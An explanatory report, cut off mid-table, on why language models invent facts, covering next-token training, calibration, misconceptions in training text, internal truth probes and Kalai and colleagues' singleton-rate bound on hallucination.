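# Why language models are accurate only as a by-product of training, and when they invent facts instead of recalling them

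## How a language model is trained and what counts as an invented fact

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its answers by repeating that prediction, one word after another. The answers are often right, although nothing in the longest stage of training checks whether a sentence is true. At other times the model makes up a specific answer, in the same fluent prose it uses when it is right.

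On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, a test they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name don't match PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The paper gives Production Guild of Great Britain as a valid answer. Kalai and colleagues remark that a reliable human assistant who had never heard of the guild would have admitted it or asked for more context.

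### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first cuts a text into tokens and replaces each one with an index number. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to be split into more pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Language models are known to have trouble counting the letters in a word, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to receiving text as tokens.

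For any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the line "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives *all* a probability of .44, *the* .33, *your* .15 and *that* .08. To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the line and runs the model again on the result. If it picks *all*, the model then gives *the* a probability of .77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore .44 × .77, or about .34. The probability of a whole paragraph is calculated the same way, by multiplying together the probability of each token given the text before it.

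Sampling means picking each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the example, *all* would be picked 44 times in a hundred and *that* eight times. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers. *Why language models hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the PGGB paper, reports asking a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real birthday is in autumn. The answers probably varied because no single date had a high probability. Einstein's birthday appears on a great many pages, so one date should get nearly all the probability, and repeated answers will mostly agree.

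### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, largely determines their values. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised to study how predictable English is. A player guesses the next piece of a hidden text, learns the right answer, and uses the corrected text to guess the following piece. In pretraining, the model similarly predicts the next token over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

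The model is scored by its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with *all*, the example model's loss is −ln .44, or about 0.82. If it continues with *that*, the loss is −ln .08, or about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The only objective of training is to lower the average loss.

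A model's parameters come to store facts as a by-product of training. When the training text contains the words "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", the model can lower its loss by putting probability on *Virginia Woolf*. If the text had named somebody else, putting probability on that name would have lowered the loss instead. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the OpenAI post that announced the preprint, points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

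Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That reply is a good guess at how a page of such requests would continue.

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to many thousands of sample instructions. Next, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response need not be true. In one comparison that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the preferred answer states that Americans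 call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". In another, a definition from a health agency's page is preferred to "I don't know what malaria is". Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct responses to problems whose answers a program can check. These are typically mathematics problems and logic puzzles, rather than questions about what an acronym stands for or when someone was born.

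After training, the parameters stay fixed, and whatever a user types goes into the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model is given to answer from, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results. The prompt changes the activity in the network but not the parameters, so the model keeps nothing from the conversation when it ends.

A model can therefore take a fact from its parameters or from text in the prompt. If someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and supplies no other text, the model has to recall Darwin from its parameters. If the user pastes in the title page, the model can copy the name from it, and the reply is a grounded answer. The question about PGGB didn't include any text from which the model could copy the answer.

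### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure the forecaster uses. Kalai and colleagues borrow this comparison from the statistician A. P. Dawid and apply it to language models.

Predictions can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful or wrong. If it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong, with zero confidence in each answer, would have no calibration error. A language model's "confidence" can also mean either the probabilities the network computes or what the model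 states in words ("I'm 90 per cent sure"), and the two may not match.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know" or asking what the question refers to. A model can therefore respond to a factual question with a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

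Good calibration does not by itself make a model abstain. Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and so gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. These probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty, but sampling will still produce one of the dates unless the model has also learned to put probability on "I don't know".

### Five kinds of wrong answer

Wrong answers come from quite different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

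Some of a model's false statements repeat mistakes that people made in the training text. A model that states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is repeating a common falsehood, and the sentence is a good prediction of what people write. Cleaner training text would reduce these errors but would not remove the other kinds. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on error-free text will still make some facts up.

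The PGGB answers, by contrast, are inventions, since the web is unlikely to have many pages about a Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth. The models were asked what the four letters stand for, could not produce the real expansion, and instead gave a phrase of the right general form.

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact that its parameters contain. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model may be able to tell a user that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. If it names another band, the user can't tell this error from one made because the fact was missing. Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for more training data or a bigger model, while stored facts that the model fails to retrieve call for changes in post-training. A single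 wrong answer rarely reveals which of the two happened. The PGGB test, for example, doesn't show whether any of the three models had stored the guild's name.

In other cases the right answer is in the prompt and the model misreads it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a made-up news story in which a company, TechCorp, reports revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. The faulty summary says that TechCorp exceeded expectations, although getting this right required no recall of facts about the company.

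Models also make reasoning errors. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek advise a user who wants a clean car and lives 50 metres from a car wash to walk there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put a 100-metre version of the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answer. Adding details about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30 per cent, while instructions that made the model spell out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85 per cent. The experiment was small, with twenty trials per condition on one model, but the large gap between these rates suggests that the model failed mostly because it skipped a step of reasoning and only partly because it lacked information.

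The rest of this report is mainly about inventions and the failed retrievals that cause some of them. Repeated falsehoods and misreadings appear mostly for comparison, and reasoning errors hardly appear at all.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Most researchers would call the PGGB answers hallucinations, but they disagree about what else the word covers. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots were answering questions without a source document, the word came to mean false statements about the world.

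The older and newer senses of "hallucination" can conflict. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination by the summarisation standard, because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct by the question-answering standard. Liu and colleagues would settle such cases by having researchers declare in advance which reference decides what is true, and count any claim that is false by that reference as a hallucination. This definition is sensible for building tests but too broad for explaining causes, because it groups the TechCorp summary with the PGGB answers.

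Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors, and they show that the field is far from agreeing. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

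Replacing the word has not helped much. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that patients give, without intending to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. But "confabulation" has at least three technical meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that no rephrasing of the question corrects. If some rephrasing brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that may change from one sample to the next. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can spot scientific errors, applies it to fluent, plausible text with subtle inaccuracies. If a model confidently gave the same wrong birthday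 however the question was phrased, the error would clearly be confabulation by Kim and colleagues' definition, but it might not count under the definition based on changing answers.

In this report, "invention" means specific false content that a model produces when it cannot retrieve the fact. The term applies whether or not the fact was ever in the model's parameters, and it does not classify the answer as a lie, a guess or bullshit. Abstentions and correct guesses do not count as inventions. Where researchers give a "hallucination rate", this report keeps their term because the figure may include other kinds of errors.

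## What next-word prediction rewards: plausible text directly, true text indirectly

Pretraining teaches a model whatever helps it to predict text. Knowing the truth often helps, but not always, and the argument that accuracy is a by-product has three premises:

1. The loss measures how well the model predicts the training text and has no term for truth.
2. Grammar and style recur in every sentence, while any particular fact recurs rarely. A model therefore learns to write fluently sooner, and more reliably, than it learns most facts.
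3. Most texts that mention a stable, well-known fact agree about it, so predicting them well usually means getting the fact right.

Together, these points imply that a base model will write fluently about almost anything, get widely reported facts right, do badly on rare ones and repeat falsehoods that many people write. We can see from the formula that the loss has no term for truth, but the claims about frequency and agreement need evidence.

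### The loss has no term for truth

Suppose a thousand web pages contain the words "If you break a mirror, you will", followed by seven years of bad luck on 600 of them and by glass to sweep up on the other 400. The model gets the lowest average loss, 0.97 bits, by giving these endings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. (One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used in the previous section.) A more truthful model that gave the superstition a probability of 0.1 and the broken glass 0.9 would have an average loss of 2.05 bits. Further training would move the superstition's probability back toward 0.6.

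Developers can shift these proportions by choosing what to train on. If they removed 500 of the superstitious pages, the best prediction would favour the true ending by four to one. But the improvement would come entirely from the choice of pages, because the loss would still measure only how well the predictions match the pages.

### How many bits a fact is worth

If a model gives every date a probability of 1 in 365, its loss each time someone's birthday appears in the training text is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The loss falls to zero if the model gives the correct date a probability of 1.

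Suppose a slightly better grasp of grammar or style lowers the loss by a hundredth of a bit per token. That small gain applies to every token, and a training run may have trillions of them.

| What the model learns | Saving each time | Occurrences | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday that appears once | 8.5 bits | 1 | 8.5 bits |
| A birthday that appears 10,000 times | 8.5 bits | 10,000 | 85,000 bits |
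| A small improvement in grammar or style | 0.01 bit | 1 trillion | 10 billion bits |

The small improvement in style lowers the total loss as much as correctly predicting the birthday in 1.2 billion mentions. To get the same reduction from famous people's birthdays, the model would have to learn about 117,000 of them, each mentioned 10,000 times. These figures also assume the largest possible gain from each mention, and the gain is smaller when the surrounding text already gives away the month or the page has the wrong date. Learning grammar lowers the loss much further than learning birthdays, though this doesn't mean grammar is easy to learn.

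Storing a fact also uses some of the model's limited capacity. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as the first part of a compressed file. The second part holds whatever else a computer would need to reconstruct the training text exactly, and its length is the model's total loss in bits. By this measure, recording a birthday in the model adds at least 8.5 bits to the first part, plus something to tie the date to the person. It shortens the second part by about 8.5 bits each time the birthday appears in the training text, so recording a birthday that appears once doesn't shorten the file, while recording one that appears 10,000 times takes 85,000 bits off the second part. A model with limited capacity should therefore learn syntax first, then common knowledge, then rarer facts.

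Pan and colleagues model this mathematically, treating every sentence as a combination of a syntactic pattern and a piece of knowledge. They derive an upper bound on the avoidable part of the loss after training on N sentences. The syntax term in this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the knowledge term shrinks only as 1/N^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the frequencies of facts are distributed. If α were 0.5, training on a hundred times more text would cut the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the knowledge term by only a factor of 10.

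They also trained models of several sizes on text about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The smaller models learned only the most frequent facts, and each size failed on facts below a certain frequency, even ones that appeared many times in training. Real sentences don't separate neatly into syntax and knowledge, so the exact rates may not apply to them, but the order of learning probably does, because it follows from how often each pattern recurs. The next section gives a theorem about the extreme case, facts that appear only once.

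### The objection that good prediction requires the truth

Accuracy can be a by-product of training without being an accident, because one way to predict text about the world is to know how the world works. Someone who had to predict the next entry in a long table of sunrise times would do best by learning how the sun's path changes through the year. They could use that one pattern to predict thousands of entries, whereas they would have to memorise each random misprint separately. If true statements generally fit together like this and errors are scattered, a model that predicts text well enough will have to learn a great deal of truth.

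In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea by training models on text containing 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the combined probability it gave to every wrong solution that the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the total.

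When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59 per cent share. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions followed the consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. Its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, and was below 50 mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable.

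Earlier experiments of this kind made the preference for truth look much stronger because they compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer at a time. Suppose half the answers in the training text are correct and the errors take ten equally common forms. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong form 5 per cent. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for truth. The same 86-million-parameter model scored 87 per cent by that measure. The first version of Krestnikov's work relied on this comparison, and the later version withdraws the result.

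A further test used models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible errors but changed how errors were selected for the training text. When the model could learn which wrong solution went with which problem, the correct solution's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent. The models did partly resist one false rule, an exception to the general pattern for which Krestnikov has no explanation. The experiments also don't establish that compression causes the preference against random errors, since two attempts to show this turned out to measure something else.

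The objection therefore holds for haphazard errors but not for systematic ones. Popular misconceptions are mostly systematic. For example, nearly everyone who believes that broken mirrors bring bad luck gives the same number of years. Krestnikov's models were small and trained on little besides mathematics, so their training data contained few other facts that could conflict with a false rule. A model also trained on physics and medicine may be more likely to treat a superstition as an outlier, at least when predicting texts meant to be accurate.

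### Misconceptions and fiction

Questions that many people answer wrongly are a good test, because the answer people would probably give differs from the true one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 such questions for *TruthfulQA*, on subjects including health, law, conspiracy theories and superstitions. They tested many candidate questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and discarded those it consistently got right. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements in 58 per cent of its answers, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

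Surprisingly, larger models did worse. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues called false answers that are probable given the training text "imitative falsehoods", and argued that models that are better at predicting text should produce more of them.

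Lin and colleagues tested two other explanations for why larger models were less truthful. To see whether odd wording was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the wording was probably not to blame. Small models might also have seemed truthful because they were vague, since "No comment" counted as a truthful answer. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where being vague didn't help. The researchers concluded that making models bigger was a less promising way to make them truthful than training them to do something other than imitate web text.

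The trend has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores seem to rise with size even among base models, although the paper cautions that this might not hold in a rigorous test with free-form answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement seems to come from post-training, which can reward accuracy directly and is covered in a later section.

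Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, offers a way to reconcile the old result with the new one. Across 63 base models from 16 families, TruthfulQA scores in most families first fell as the models got better at completing everyday descriptions, then rose as the models grew further. The turning point ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. For Pythia, the family analyzed in most detail, the estimate was 3.5 billion, but the uncertainty range extends to 13.4 billion, beyond the largest Pythia model. Families whose developers had carefully selected or generated the training text, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no dip. Model families differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if models get their truthfulness from their training text.

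TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false option for each question. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it, which suggests that the models had not been exploiting the flaw. *Judging by the cover* reports that superficial clues remain in the new version, and that only 476 of its 790 pairs survive a filter designed to remove them. Small differences in score therefore mean little, but it is hard to explain the disappearance of the old trend by such clues alone.

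Better prediction first increases the number of imitative falsehoods and later reduces it. One plausible reason is that the web contains debunkings as well as superstitions. A weak predictor may learn only that text about broken mirrors often mentions bad luck, while a stronger one can also learn that a page of careful questions and answers is likely to reject the superstition.

Fiction shows why context matters. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. When asked how to deal with a suspected vampire, it suggested inviting the vampire in and then using a stake. Both answers would be good predictions in a story, and they are errors only because the user wanted an answer about the real world. A model can avoid such errors only if it recognizes what kind of text it is continuing.

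### How a model comes to separate true from false without labels

Although the loss has no term for truth, researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as its input. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) report that a probe on Meta's Llama 3 8B distinguished true statements from altered ones with over 95 per cent accuracy in one set of statements. The encoding is "linear" because a flat boundary separates the model's internal activity for true statements from its activity for false ones.

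Ravfogel and colleagues propose that such a signal develops because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Recognising the first claim as false therefore helps a model predict the second.

Their direct evidence for this clustering is thin. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1 per cent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, rather than whether its claims are true. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" counts as a false event even if the sentence is true.

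The case is stronger in an artificial language, where Ravfogel and colleagues could control the clustering. Each training example had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute. One might stand for "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

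H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bit when 99 per cent are.

Even this small gain was enough for a one-layer model to learn to predict when the text would depart from the facts, though it learned the facts first. With 99 per cent true examples and 512 subjects, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. By then it was almost certain of the correct second attribute, even when the first had been false. A probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the correct second attribute after a false first one.

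Ravfogel and colleagues traced how the signal arises in a simplified version of this model. The network combines the attribute it has stored for the subject with the attribute in the text. If the two match, parts of their contributions cancel, leaving a list of numbers with a smaller overall magnitude. The next step rescales every such list to a standard magnitude. After a match, this enlarges what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. After a mismatch, less cancels, and the prediction stays spread over several attributes.

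In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject, so a misconception that most pages repeated would also count as true. The signal can therefore help a model detect that a statement departs from the usual account, but it doesn't help when the usual account is wrong.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar but less tidy sequence in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of test facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24 to 88 per cent. A probe's score for detecting whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two improved together for much of training. They found no sign that the rescaling step created the signal in this larger model, and they present their mechanism as one possible route among several.

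Llama 3 8B also behaved as the clustering hypothesis predicts. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the correct ending became more probable again. Falsehoods in the prompt had evidently led the model to predict more falsehoods, even though the right answer was available to it.

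Role-play can have an even stronger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested Google's Gemma on a scripted conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The paper tracked a direction in Gemma's activity that had separated factual answers from non-factual ones. The direction reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that factual answers now registered as non-factual, but it stayed roughly the same for unrelated questions. Although Gemma had not written the conversation, the result suggests that the direction partly reflects what counts as true in the text at hand.

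### Reliable sources as a guide to truth

An older explanation of the internal signal is based on who wrote the text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that reliable sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model could group these sources into a "truthful persona". The model could then use the persona on a new topic, much as a reader might trust an encyclopedia on an unfamiliar subject.

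Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, based only on the model's internal activity while it processed the question. The probe did better than chance, with an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65 per cent. When they trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated ones rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers cut that share to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia did not improve it.

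Some of that gain may come from the benchmark's format, since "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. So there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new topics than that truthfulness does.

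A second experiment showed how the training text could create such a persona. Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on equations labelled with the name of an invented source. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. When some sources were reliable across all operators, the model predicted that a generally reliable source would also use the true meaning of an operator that had never appeared with that source in training. When each source was right about a different set of operators, the model predicted that even the most reliable source would use the false meaning of such an operator.

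Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the small model's activity, whichever source it was imitating. The model had apparently computed both answers and used the name of the source to choose between them. If large models work similarly, a little further training could change which answer they give without teaching them new facts. Large models, however, have to infer the source from unlabeled text.

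Later work is a reason for caution about all of these probes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested common methods on 16 open models and found no reliable truth direction that carried over from one kind of statement to another. In some settings the probes did worse than asking the model directly. True and false statements did not lie at opposite ends of a single scale, and statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", produced a third pattern. Models seem to carry information about truth, but a probe that works on statements about capital cities may fail on statements about medicines.

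### What is true and what sounds true

True statements usually sound true, so a model can do well on most tests by tracking plausibility alone. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on claims where the two conflict. The prompt lists easy claims, each marked true or false, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" (true) and "the Renaissance began in Japan" (false). These examples fit two rules equally well, "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true". The model then has to judge either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 common misconceptions.

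Wen and colleagues ran the test on copies of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pretraining. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell as the models switched back and forth between following plausibility and following truth, rather than shifting steadily toward truth.

The same thing happened in other tests where a shallow pattern competed with the real task. In one, the answers to a list of addition and subtraction problems ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the final problem broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B got 81 per cent of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7 per cent. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout pretraining.

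Noise probably doesn't explain the swings. One further training step hardly changed the results, even with a high learning rate, and averaging five saved copies reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and deeper methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. In a small trial on the arithmetic test, they could keep a model using either method by choosing its training text. Larger models used the deeper method more often but still switched between the two on harder tasks.

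This is some of the most direct evidence that a low loss does not guarantee that a model will try to produce true text, since models with nearly the same loss can follow different rules. It does not show that models lose facts and regain them. A model may still have the length of Mercury's day stored in its parameters even when the examples in the prompt lead it to produce whatever sounds right.

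## Why a model trained on error-free text still invents rare facts

A base model trained only on true sentences would have no falsehoods to repeat, but it would still invent facts such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove this for an idealised kind of fact. They show that a well-calibrated model trained on enough text has a minimum error rate close to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data.

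The proof first shows that a calibrated model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones must also write false ones. It then shows that if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, no model can judge whether a stated birthday is correct better than chance.

### Turning a text generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues describe a test they call the "is-it-valid" problem, in which a model has to mark statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements are new samples of the kind of text the model trained on, so they are all true. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones.

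A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. If the list contains |E| errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. That threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and chose among them evenly. For any model and any error-free source of training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

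err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

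The factor of 2 arises because half of the test consists of errors. Each error the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose true statements that the model rejects make up 40 per cent of the source text. They make up 20 per cent of the test, so they add 20 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, the model also puts 40 per cent of its own probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 40 per cent must be on errors.

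A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and so rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 per cent.

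### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

A large δ would cancel the other terms and make the bound useless, but pretraining tends to remove it. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on statements above the threshold, but such statements make up only 60 per cent of the text, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by about 0.64 and rescaling everything to sum to 1 would bring the model's share down to 60 per cent. This would lower the average loss by about 0.02 without the model learning any new facts.

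The same holds for any nonzero δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplying factor when the factor is 1. If the slope isn't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems safe for a large model.

This kind of calibration is weak because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. As evidence that real base models are calibrated, OpenAI's preprint of the paper reproduces a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its results closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala use the same chart in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which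 contains an earlier version of the theorem, but they note that choosing between four options differs from generating facts freely. The chart therefore supports the assumption only indirectly.

### From missing birthdays to the singleton rate

We can calculate a number from the bound only if we know how badly a model must do on the test. Kalai and colleagues work this out for "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible ones, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. Birthdays come close to this. The training text is a list of N questions with their answers, some of which may be "I don't know".

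Kalai and colleagues' "key trick" concerns people whose birthdays the list never gives. The model would have turned out the same whatever those birthdays were, so one can imagine choosing them at random after training. Whether the model accepts or rejects a date then makes no difference to its expected score, and it misjudges these questions half the time on average. Doubling that gives 100 per cent, so the minimum error rate is roughly the probability that the next example gives a birthday the training text never gave.

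Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing estimated it as the share of examples that appear exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953.

A set of ten examples shows why this works. Einstein's birthday appears in six of them, Marie Curie's in two, and a baker's and an electrician's in one each. If one example is removed, the other nine still contain the same birthday unless it was the baker's or the electrician's. Two of the ten examples would therefore have been new, so the estimated chance that an eleventh will be new is 20 per cent. Half of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20 per cent because it is a share of examples, not of people.

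Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 100 million examples, the formula in the proof gives a 99 per cent chance that the singleton rate falls within about 0.11 percentage points of the missing mass.

Combining these steps gives the theorem for arbitrary facts. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

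With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. Subtracting both from 0.20 gives a minimum error rate of 18.0 per cent. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is 2.42, so the bound is far below zero and gives no information. At this singleton rate, the bound first rises above zero at around 330,000 examples.

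Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is, with 99 per cent probability, at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question (again 364). The table compares this upper limit with the minimum error rate for the same singleton rate of 20 per cent.

| Training examples | Sample-size correction in the minimum | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the model in the proof |
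|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none | 61% |
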